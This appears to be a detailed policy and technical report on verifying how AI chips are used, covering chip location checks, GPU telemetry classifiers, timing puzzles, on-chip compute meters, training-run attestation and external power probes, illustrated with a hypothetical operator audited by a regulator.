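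Foster says that NVIDIA went further in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster recalled the reaction of the company's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put anything in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The only source for the account is therefore Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. It is still plausible, because the basic ping is simple and uses a signing key that NVIDIA's chips already have.

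Supporters have also pointed to Google, which already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters. Its system is good evidence that location checks can run on a large fleet, but almost none that they can withstand a hostile owner, because Google has no reason to deceive itself about where its chips are. The H100 prototypes leave much the same question open. "Feasible" can mean that engineers could build the system within a year or that a smuggler could not defeat it, and the two sides have often used the word in different senses. The first claim now looks hard to dispute, but the second depends on the keys, the register and the landmarks.

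In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America notes that the company would not elaborate at the time on whether the software could prevent smuggling. On 3 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Monitoring software is useful to an owner who wants to find missing chips, but a smuggler would prefer not to run it, so its value for enforcement depends on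 whether a law or a sales contract makes it compulsory.

China objects to the whole approach, and in July 2026 it denounced the plan to add three chip measures to the US defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers elsewhere may also worry about chips that a foreign government can control. IAPS presents location checks as a way for owners to make verifiable claims rather than a means of spying on them, but it also suggests that regulators could one day slow down or disable chips in the wrong place. The draft that CSIS examined postponed such powers until after a feasibility study. CSIS warned that badly designed controls could still make customers lose trust in American chipmakers.

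By early December 2026 the bill was closer to becoming law than it had ever been. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval the measures needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was a little less certain. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

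Congressman Foster already plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. If the licence depended on a ping, a slow reply could lead to a shutdown instead of an inspection, even for an honest owner with a poor connection. The rate of false alarms would therefore first have to fall below what is tolerable in a system that only generates leads.

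## Usage counters read through the operator's software

A location check can show that a GPU is in Rotterdam, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The cheapest evidence of how a GPU is being used is telemetry, the readings a chip reports about its own power, temperature, memory and activity. Data centres already collect it to find overheated and faulty machines. The drawback for a regulator is that the readings come through the operator's own software.

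### From the sensor to the verifier

NVIDIA's GPUs provide nine basic readings through a software library called NVML. They cover how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Collecting them does not noticeably slow the GPU. They contain no training data and no part of the model, so a company might accept them more readily than an inspection of its code.

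A sensor or counter on the chip takes each reading and the GPU's firmware collects it. The driver, the server program that operates the GPU, passes it to NVML. A monitoring program then fetches it and sends it over the network. The driver, NVML and the monitoring program normally run on Halden's server, under the control of its administrators.

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, works in much the same way. A program on each server streams readings to a cloud service, and NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. The service also checks attestation reports from Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, daily or on demand. But the signed evidence that NVIDIA describes covers the integrity of the GPU and its firmware, and the company doesn't mention the GPU signing its power or activity readings. Unsigned readings are adequate for an owner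 looking for broken GPUs, but a regulator with access to the service could have good evidence of which firmware a GPU is running and only unsigned figures for how hard it has worked.

### Telling training from inference

In training, a GPU first runs text through the model (the forward pass), then works backwards to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers should change (the backward pass), and finally updates them. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so if the forward pass costs F operations per token (a word or part of a word), the totals are roughly

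inference: F

training: F + 2F = 3F.

An operator can spread the extra work over a longer period but cannot avoid it without giving up the updates. Total energy is still a poor test on its own, because a GPU that handles three million tokens of customers' questions does about as much arithmetic as one that trains on one million. A classifier also has to use changes in the readings over time.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well this works. They recorded the nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which they had disguised. The remaining 537 were inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each,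 and gave these to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training workloads and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other workloads. It also did well on GPU models it had not been trained on, which matters because a regulator would otherwise have to retrain it for each new chip.

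A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is still rather high for a large data centre. If Halden used all 10,000 of its GPUs for inference, the classifier would flag about 300 of them in any half-minute. The Inspectorate could wait for repeated flags before it acted, which would help if the errors were random, but much less if the classifier kept misclassifying the same unusual but innocent program.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds, retraining it after each. A version trained only on ordinary workloads missed one of the disguises every time. Once a disguise was in the training data, the classifier caught every example of it. Disguises missing from the training data should matter more to a regulator, and the average detection rate for these was 95.2 per cent when the evader had no access to the classifier. In the hardest cases, the evader had studied the internals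 of the previous version, and the retrained classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. The Inspectorate would be wise to keep its classifier secret and retrain it often.

Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, partly because GPUs that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. Detection rates were at least 99.6 per cent, even for unseen disguises. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many GPUs, but the largest experiments used eight GPUs in one server, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for 10,000.

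### Copied readings

These detection rates assume that the readings are real. That is often a fair assumption when a cloud company checks its customers, because the company can collect the readings itself. A customer who rents a GPU can disguise a program but does not control the underlying server. Confidential computing makes collection harder. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's GPUs in this mode give the server's management controller only anonymous information about the card's health.

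Halden controls its own servers, including the software that passes on their sensor readings. The sensors are probably accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall, and for ordinary workloads each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the plug. This is good evidence that a machine reports its power accurately when nobody has tampered with it, but it is no evidence about what a dishonest operator's software would pass on.

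As Gargiulo and Kulp warn, a better classifier is no help if that software replays old readings. A classifier that receives a faithful copy of readings from honest inference has to treat the copy and the original alike:

P(flag | copied readings) = P(flag | honest inference).

With a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, the Inspectorate would catch about 3 per cent of the copies. It could lower the classifier's threshold for flagging a reading, but it would then flag genuine readings at the same higher rate. Better training data would not help either, because the two sets of readings do not differ.

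Further research on classifiers might improve the 43 per cent detection rate for disguised training in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. A better classifier may not need examples of the disguises, since a detector described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learned only from permitted work and still flagged disguised training. The 3 per cent detection rate for copied readings can improve only if the Inspectorate gets its readings by a safer route.

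### Three conditions for trusting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari accept that their result depends on genuine counter readings, and set three conditions for using the classifier against an operator who owns the hardware.

The monitoring program has to get the counter values through a protected read path, from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as verified firmware on the GPU. Otherwise, Halden's driver could invent readings before anything signed them.

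The readings also need a signed channel to the verifier, with a key rooted in the hardware, nonces, and limits on how often the monitor answers. This rules out readings swapped in transit, whether they come from another workload or from last week. But if Halden's software could hold a reading before the GPU signed it, an old reading could still get a fresh signature. The protected path should therefore attach the nonce as it takes the reading, and sign with the key registered to that GPU.

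Finally, the verifier needs attestation of the monitoring software, including the classifier and the code that calculates its statistics. This rules out a substitute program that labels everything as inference, which would be altered code rather than a false input. The Inspectorate could also run the classifier on its own computers, but Halden would then have to send it second-by-second readings from every GPU and might consider this a threat to its trade secrets.

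If all three conditions held, the Inspectorate could trust the readings about as much as it trusts the GPU's report on its own firmware. It would still have to deal with disguised training and unregistered GPUs. The read path looks like the largest gap, since commercial products already include signing keys and attested software. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that even the H100 has no sealed record of its use, and privileged software on the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. They looked for a way to do without the counters.

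### Puzzles with a time limit

One proposal is to give the GPU a puzzle and time its answer. Each puzzle contains a nonce, and a GPU that is busy with other work will take longer to solve it. The verifier uses its own clock, so it does not need to rely on the GPU's reports of its activity.

Monfared and colleagues describe four settings, which differ in what the verifier can trust:

- neither the server nor the GPU;
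- a TEE on the server, but not the GPU;
- a server and GPU that both run in a confidential-computing mode, though without guaranteed accounting of how the GPU is used;
- a secure server with an untrusted GPU attached.

They concentrate on the case where the verifier trusts neither, which is closest to the Inspectorate's position with Halden.

One of their puzzles asks for a number x whose hash falls below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average, and the verifier can check the answer with a single hash. The solving time depends heavily on luck, so one slow answer means very little. The average of n answers has a typical relative error of about

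1/√n,

which means that the verifier needs about 100 answers to estimate the average time to within 10 per cent. Another puzzle consists of many steps that the GPU must carry out in order, and its timing is much more regular. A third uses large matrix multiplications, the kind of arithmetic that dominates AI work.

The researchers tried the first two puzzles on a T4, a small older GPU, and the matrix puzzle on an H100. In each case, running a language model on the same GPU changed the solving times. Larger models caused longer delays in the hash and matrix puzzles, so the timings gave some indication of the GPU's load.

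In the remaining test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a calculation that needs those data. When the researchers moved the data to the server's main memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was too large to fit beside the data, so part of the data had to be moved out, which caused a detectable delay.

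The three puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test hardly affects power use or speed, but it occupies three-quarters of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100, which is more than a company serving large models could spare. The test would make more sense for GPUs that are supposed to be idle, for example during an agreed pause in training.

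A slow answer shows only that something delayed it. The competing jobs in these experiments were mainly language model inference, so the results don't establish whether timing can distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed detections. They present the tests as indicators of use, not as proof that a GPU has run a particular computation.

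As with a location check, Halden gains nothing by adding delay, since a late answer makes a GPU look busier. Relaying the puzzle to another GPU is a greater concern. The researchers propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences, but it identifies only the model of GPU, and they accept that another GPU of the same model could solve the puzzle. That may be acceptable for checking whether a customer gets the type of chip it paid for. But Halden has 10,000 similar GPUs, so an answer from one is little evidence about the others. The Inspectorate could challenge all the registered GPUs at once so that none is free to help another, but this would interrupt the work of every GPU in the hall.

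### Counting operations on the chip

A meter inside the chip could count operations as the chip performed them. The Inspectorate could then add up the counts instead of estimating how busy each GPU had been and for how long. It would also be hard to distort the counts with false inputs, because the meter would measure the arithmetic directly rather than depend on a file or a sensor's surroundings.

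The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory access and data traffic. Ansari considers adapting these counters to be the cheapest way to meter computation, but also the most vulnerable to an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset them. This helps a programmer time one piece of code, but it would ruin a record of a month's computing.

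NVIDIA's confidential mode switches these counters off, although Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer mode that keeps the encryption and makes the counters available again. For governance, it would be better if only the signing hardware could read the detailed counts and it reported a monthly total, which would reveal much less about the work than a reading every second.

O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that users cannot reset and counters that can only go up. The count must survive a power loss, but permanent memory is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. They suggest saving the count about once an hour and using a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, Halden's 10,000 GPUs would perform about 1.4 × 10^22 operations in an hour, or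 0.14 per cent of the European threshold. Losing one hour's count would hardly matter, but the capacitor prevents such losses from adding up.

Ansari compares the reuse of existing counters with two more secure designs. One would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each allowing a certain amount of computing before it needed new authorisation. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but they would be physically exposed across its surface. The other would put a separate guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure. This processor would be easier to protect, but it would create a single point of failure.

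Even with perfect meters, it would still be necessary to work out how much computation went into one model. Suppose GPU A performs 100 operations and sends the result to B and C, which each perform another 50 and send their results to D. If D adds the totals B and C report, it gets 150 + 150 = 300, although the three GPUs performed only 200 operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each result carry a verifiable receipt for the work behind it. If the receipts list each GPU's contribution separately, D can count A's 100 operations once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log covering a million sources would need about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange.

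An accurate count can also differ from an honest declaration. During training, GPUs often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes the operations the model requires from those the hardware performs. Unless the rules specify which to report, the Inspectorate could find a 50 per cent discrepancy at a company that has done nothing wrong, or let a company that has hidden a third of its work blame the gap on repeated calculations.

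Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If development began in January 2027, they would become sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035, and older chips without meters could still be running then.

In the meantime, Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, and reserving sealed processors for international agreements. This seems sensible, but the existing counters would mainly help the regulator catch honest mistakes, because a provider that can be trusted not to alter its counters can probably be trusted to report its own figures.

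## Attesting a training run: data, code and undeclared work

Even an exact count of operations would not show what Halden Compute had trained. Suppose Halden declares one run to the Chip Inspectorate. It claims to have started a language model from random numbers, trained it for 100,000 updates on a licensed collection of books and web pages, and finished with the model it now sells. Every update in such a run applies the same rule:

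(new weights, new state) = f(weights, state, batch).

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The state is the training method's working memory, mostly running averages of recent adjustments. The batch is the next portion of data, and f is the program that carries out the update.

To confirm the declaration, the Inspectorate would have to check the starting weights, the program and every batch, and make sure each update began where the previous one ended. It would also need to know whether Halden's GPUs had done anything else that month.

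### Snapshots and transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early plan for such checks. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, at moments the owner could not predict. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the program, its settings and copies of the weights saved during training. An inspector who retrieved a snapshot would ask for the transcript that explained it, then rerun parts of the transcript on a cluster that both sides trusted. If the rerun produced the same weights, that part of the transcript was probably true.

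A dishonest owner might still write a transcript afterwards to fit the snapshot. Shavit therefore wanted owners to commit to their data in advance and generate the starting weights from a known random seed. Both rules take away choices that an owner could otherwise make later to fit the snapshot.

The transcript was a variant of proof of learning, an idea from 2021 in which a trainer saves its progress so that someone else can rerun the steps between saves. Researchers later found that a dishonest trainer could forge the proofs in early schemes. The trainer also had to save the weights so often that Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, call the method impractical at scale.

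In newer designs, a TEE or a signing program makes the record during training, so the trainer no longer writes it alone. If a design involves rerunning some of the training steps, those steps are chosen only after the trainer has committed to the results.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted recorder, because it shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the data. But *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs can slow training more than a thousandfold even for models with only 10 million parameters, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

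### Hashing the data as training reads it

Hashing Halden's whole dataset before training starts is not enough to certify it, because Halden could change a file after the TEE had hashed it. Large datasets do not fit in a TEE's protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk that Halden controls.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, solve this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it into protected memory. Training usually reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different answer every time. Their system multiplies the hashes together instead:

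D = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n),

where the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect a product, so D is the same whichever record the program reads first. The number beside each record is the position that the program asked for. If Halden's disk supplied record 3 in answer to a request for record 7, the product would change.

When the run ends, the TEE signs a report that covers D, the model's design, the training settings and the finished model, together with the GPU's own attestation. The Inspectorate can then check that this model was trained on this data without seeing the model or the data.

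Certifying a training run adds little to its running time. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on an H100. Certification added about three seconds to a run of nearly seven hours when the dataset was held in protected memory, and about 24 minutes when it was read from disk. Each record took roughly 2.4 milliseconds to hash whatever the task, so the delay was proportionally larger for lighter work. Calculating simple statistics over the same dataset took 577 minutes with certification and 332 without.

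An operator can also link several certificates. One might show that a program produced a cleaned dataset from a raw one, another that training on the cleaned dataset produced a certain model, and a third that the model achieved a certain score on a safety test. The output hash in each certificate must match the input hash in the next.

However, the chain has to begin with a file that no earlier certificate covers. The verifier checks that file by comparing its hash with a reference value from a trusted authority. This works for a well-known public dataset because its publisher can post the hash. But nobody outside Halden has a hash for Halden's private collection, so the chain would look just as sound if a tenth of the collection's books were pirated.

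The Inspectorate could learn something about the contents without reading them. Since the system can certify a statistic calculated over a dataset, an attested program could count the documents that mention a particular family of viruses and report only the total. This would catch a careless operator, but it would miss documents that Halden had reworded or translated unless the program could detect those too. It also would not show who wrote the documents.

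Chantasantitam and colleagues' system doesn't recompute any of the training, so the verifier relies entirely on the hardware. They trust Intel's TDX and the H100, and exclude physical attacks such as tapping the memory connections or swapping GPUs. They used a proof-checking tool to show that the protocol resists forgery under those assumptions. But with an Intel key like the one the TEE.fail researchers extracted, Halden could sign a certificate for a run that never took place. The system also handles only one GPU so far, and its designers leave distributed training to future work.

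### Data hidden in the program or the starting weights

Auditors read source code, but the hash of a training program identifies the compiled version. Gloria Z points out that a published source and a signed hash mean little unless someone can show that the hashed program was built from that source. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. Many build processes produce slightly different programs each time, so companies often rely on a trusted build service to vouch for the result instead.

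Even if the build is honest, data can also enter through the program. If f already contained a library of text, the model could learn from it while every declared batch was innocuous. Liu and Sharma therefore limit the program's size, since a one-megabyte program can't hold a terabyte of text. Before a GPU runs an update, ordinary machine-learning software compiles the update into a self-contained program, and their system measures and signs this compiled version.

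A developer could hide more undeclared work in the starting weights. Suppose Halden started from a model it had secretly trained for a year and declared only the last 100,000 updates. Every update in the record could be genuine, yet the record would omit most of the training. Liu and Sharma give the verifier access to the starting weights and assume that inspection would reveal any large amount of hidden information. For a run that supposedly began from random numbers, Shavit's seed is a firmer safeguard, because the Inspectorate can use it to generate the same numbers and compare them with the starting weights.

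A seed doesn't help when a developer adapts an existing model, as developers very often do. The starting weights then come from an earlier run, so the Inspectorate also needs a certificate for that run and for every run before it, back to a random start. If any of those runs predates the scheme, the model's history would have a gap.

### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma designed their system for academic publishing. They argue that machine-learning conferences receive far more papers than anyone can check (one of them, ICLR, received 60,000 submissions in 2026), and that readers shouldn't have to repeat an expensive training run to find out whether a model was trained on the test questions. A regulator has a similar problem, though the people it checks may have more to gain from cheating.

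The system records each update as follows:

1. Before the update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. Only then does it decide at random whether to check the update. In the main tests it checked 1 per cent.
4. For a checked update, it restores the earlier weights and state, runs the declared program again and compares the results.
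5. It signs the record, which also contains a hash of the previous record, with a key that it uses only once.

The fingerprints taken after one update must match those taken before the next, so Halden could not delete an awkward update from the middle of the sequence without creating a mismatch. It also could not abandon unlucky attempts and submit only one that passed, because each attempt has its own registered nonce and counts as a failure if abandoned.

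The system also stores a small hash of every stretch of text above a certain length, so a verifier can later check a claim that a particular passage was included in the training data or left out of it. An older statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has memorised its declared data, can help confirm that a passage was included. Liu and Sharma found that it did not reliably detect extra, undeclared data. Their own method looks for exact matches, so it would probably miss a paraphrased test question.

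For a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, the whole procedure increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system almost always detected substituted, added and removed data when there was enough of it to influence a model.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than those results suggest. A fingerprint has to be short, so it can't capture every possible change to the weights. The proof gives little protection against a change to very few weights that the fingerprint misses. Liu and Sharma tested this by trying to alter a small model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the system still caught every meaningful change. That is reassuring, but a determined government could put more effort into such an attack than they did.

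A regulator should worry more about who signs the record. In the fast version, a signing program runs on the trainer's own machine, and its code is scrambled to make it hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. They also describe a slower version that would remove this assumption by producing a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. Scrambled code is probably good enough for a conference leaderboard, but Halden would have months to study the program, and a copy of the signing secret would let it forge any record it wanted. Moving the signing program into a TEE would make this harder, but would require trusting the TEE's manufacturer.

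### How many records to check

Both sides save a great deal of work if the verifier checks only a sample, and the arithmetic is the same as for inspecting GPUs by sample. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

As before, if 1 per cent of the records are false (f = 1 per cent), checking a sample of 300 (k = 300) gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The size of the full collection hardly matters, so the same sample works as well for 10 million records as for 100,000. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

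The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If it does so with probability r, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − rf)^k.

At r = 0.5, the 300 checks succeed 78 per cent of the time, and at r = 0.1 only 26 per cent. At r = 0 they never succeed, however large the sample. The value of r depends on both the lie and the check. Rerunning an update is a very good way to detect that Halden reported the wrong weights, but it cannot show that a book in the batch was pirated. To find that out, the Inspectorate would have to pick 300 documents and ask the supposed publishers whether they had licensed them.

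When a system checks each step independently at a fixed rate, it is easier to count false steps. If M steps are false and each has a chance p of being checked, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

At Liu and Sharma's checking rate of 1 per cent of updates, cheating confined to 50 updates would have about a 40 per cent chance of being detected, even if every check worked perfectly. Checking 10 per cent would raise that to 99.5 per cent.

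### Checking an untrusted GPU from a TEE

Ge, Qu and colleagues use the 10 per cent rate. Their system is especially relevant to regulators because it works with GPUs that have no confidential-computing features, and many such chips are already in use.

Outsiders may want to verify a developer's claim that it trained a model with differential privacy. In this kind of training, the developer limits how much any one person's data can influence each update, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. The noise makes the model slightly worse, so a company has a motive to claim the protection without applying it.

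In this design, a TEE on the central processor keeps the official copy of the weights, generates the noise and applies every update. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic of working out how each batch should change the weights. After the GPU submits its answer, the TEE decides in secret whether to recompute it. These checks run in the background so that training doesn't have to wait, and the TEE issues a certificate only if all of them pass.

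On small language models, this made training 4.4 to 14.9 per cent slower, whereas training entirely inside the TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Checking a sample is therefore attractive, but it may be hard to scale up because the processor has to redo one step in ten at a much lower speed than the GPU. With the larger models in the tests, checking 15 per cent of steps was enough to make training wait for the checks, and the slowdown reached 30 per cent. All the experiments used a single GPU.

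Because the GPU and the processor round differently, the TEE has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer could use that tolerance to push training slightly in a desired direction at every step. Ge and colleagues have the TEE keep a running total of the differences and stop the run if the total grows too large. It recalculates unusually large differences at higher precision before deciding. These rules leave at most a 5 per cent chance that a trainer could slip the equivalent of more than about ten full-sized false updates into a run.

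A trainer that falsified only five steps would still escape detection 59 per cent of the time. Ge and colleagues accept this because, in the attacks they tried, even 50 false steps improved the model very little and exposed no measurable extra private data. They acknowledge that these results don't guarantee the same for other attacks. In the worst case, a trainer that used its false steps to target one person could weaken that person's privacy protection by a factor of hundreds.

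Whether a few false steps matter therefore depends on the rule. A limit on compute can tolerate them because they add almost nothing to total training. A rule against planting a hidden behaviour in a model might need much more frequent checks, since a small amount of carefully chosen data could be enough to plant one.

| Design | What the verifier must trust | Recomputation | Cost of certifying training | False inputs still possible |
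|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100, with no physical attacks; an authority that supplies correct hashes | None | From about 3 seconds to 24 minutes on a run of nearly seven hours | Data with a false origin or description |
| Liu and Sharma | A scrambled signing program on the trainer's machine; inspection of the starting weights | 1 per cent of updates | Up to 19 per cent more time and 11 per cent more memory | Data with a false origin; paraphrased test questions; information hidden in the starting weights |
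| Ge and colleagues | AMD's SEV-SNP | About 10 per cent of updates | 4.4 to 14.9 per cent more time on language models | Data with a false origin; a few false updates; small errors within the rounding tolerance |

No design in the table can check where the data came from. Contracts, receipts and publishers' own records are more promising evidence of its origin, and a regulator already knows how to audit them.

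### The second virtual machine

Random checks cover only the updates on the list. If Halden carried out a second training run without declaring it, none of that run's updates could be selected, and all the certificates for the declared run could still be true.

Halden could do this without a second building by using the second virtual machine that Gloria Z warns about, which the approved machine's attestation report does not cover. The isolation that keeps Halden's administrators out of each virtual machine also prevents the approved one from observing the second. Unlike a program outside the launch measurement, which can leave traces in the approved machine's behaviour, a separate virtual machine need not affect that behaviour.

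The Inspectorate could require every registered GPU to attest that it is running approved software. This would narrow the gap, because Halden would have to account for each GPU. But a report describes a GPU at one moment, and Halden could use the GPU for other work between reports. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times would leave less time for this. They would rule it out only if the approved software never gave up control of the GPU and the GPU's report showed that it had not restarted.

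Another approach is to compare the declared work with the work the hardware could have done. At full speed, Halden's GPUs could have performed 2.59 × 10^25 operations in November, but they performed 1.04 × 10^25. The difference, about 1.55 × 10^25, is larger than the declared run and well above the European threshold. Halden could not have used all of it, since a GPU waiting for data often cannot do other work. Still, ordinary inefficiency leaves so much unused capacity that this comparison alone sets only a loose limit on hidden training.

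Halden could also hide work by overstating how long a declared run took. If a run took 15 days and Halden reported 20, the GPUs would have five days for something else. To check, the Inspectorate can recompute a sample of the declared steps on the same kind of GPU, time them, and estimate how long the whole run should have taken. Gloria Z suggests combining such reruns with other random challenges and with readings of power and network traffic, so that Halden would have to keep a false account consistent with all of them.

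A more drastic solution is to leave almost no room for other work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, considers this for an international pause on training. Developers would have to prove that their chips spend more than 95 per cent of their computation on tasks an outsider can verify, or that the chips' memory is similarly full. This would leave less than 5 per cent of their computing power for secretly generating the practice answers that models learn from in reinforcement learning. Governments could also have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, which would destroy new weights before a developer could finish copying them elsewhere.

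The post's guess is that any one of several such measures would make training infeasible with current methods, and that finding a way round them would take at least a year. The estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the research, which is a large assumption in late 2026. The measures also suit a pause much better than Halden's situation, because Halden is allowed to train and a memory wipe every few minutes would ruin its declared run along with any hidden one.

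Shavit's snapshots seem more useful for detecting undeclared training than as evidence about the declared run. The GPU's firmware would take them directly from memory, whichever virtual machine was using the GPU, so Halden could not supply a false input first. Halden would have to alter the firmware, which is the kind of change attestation detects best. If undeclared training occupied 1 per cent of the hall's GPU time, 300 snapshots from random GPUs at random times would have about a 95 per cent chance of capturing it, by the same formula as before. Halden would then have to explain why a snapshot contained weights that matched no transcript.

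Chipmakers would first have to build this into their firmware, and the inspector would have to receive the snapshots in a form that did not reveal Halden's model, such as a hash. Since the sample would include only registered GPUs, Shavit also proposed monitoring chip sales.

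## Power meters and probes owned by the verifier

Shavit's snapshots would come from firmware on the chip, so the Inspectorate would still depend on reports from Halden's own hardware. It could instead measure electricity, which every operation uses. A GPU draws current in a different pattern when it is training a model than when it is answering questions. The Inspectorate could clamp its own probe round a GPU's power cable, or put its own meter where electricity enters the hall, and collect the readings without passing them through any of Halden's chips or software.

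A meter owned by the Inspectorate prevents the forged and replayed readings that make the chip's own telemetry hard to trust, because Halden's driver has no access to the meter. A stolen signing key would not help Halden either. To make the meter record the pattern of inference, Halden would have to make its GPUs actually draw current in that pattern. Workload disguise and undeclared GPUs in other halls would remain problems.

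*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends such "off-chip" devices to get around the security problems of mechanisms built into chips. It notes that someone would have to make and install the sensors, and that the verifier would probably need a separate, trusted cluster to analyse the data. This was mostly a proposal in 2025, but four studies tested parts of it between September and November 2026.

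### A probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp put their probe on a single NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and during three ordinary kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. Their classifier labelled each of the 930 recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, and it was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not learned from. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

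Training is easiest to recognise when the GPU updates the model's weights, because the current becomes quieter during this step. The researchers expect memory speed, not arithmetic, to limit the step. The pattern is slow enough that accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much cheaper probe might do. Keeping fewer readings would also greatly reduce the data from a large hall. At two bytes a reading, ten million readings a second from each of Halden's 10,000 GPUs would come to 200 gigabytes a second, while one reading in 256 would come to less than one gigabyte a second.

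The 680 recordings of disguised training were a harder test. As with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, detection depended heavily on which disguises it had already seen:

| What the classifier learned from | Ordinary training | Three of the disguises | The hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings only | 94–100% | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Ordinary recordings and every disguise except the one under test | 100% | 99–100% | 48–88% |
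| The same, with an extra test for the weight update | not reported | not reported | 98–100% |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals across the 17 models. The middle row, where the disguise is unfamiliar, is probably the best guide for a regulator. The extra test is less impressive than it looks because Gargiulo and Kulp designed it with the hardest disguise in mind. They also set it not to trigger on any of their ordinary inference recordings, so its lack of false alarms on those recordings is partly by design.

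The slowdown caused by hiding may matter more than the detection rates. Hiding reduces training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run that would take 30 days in the open would take between 42 and 98 days.

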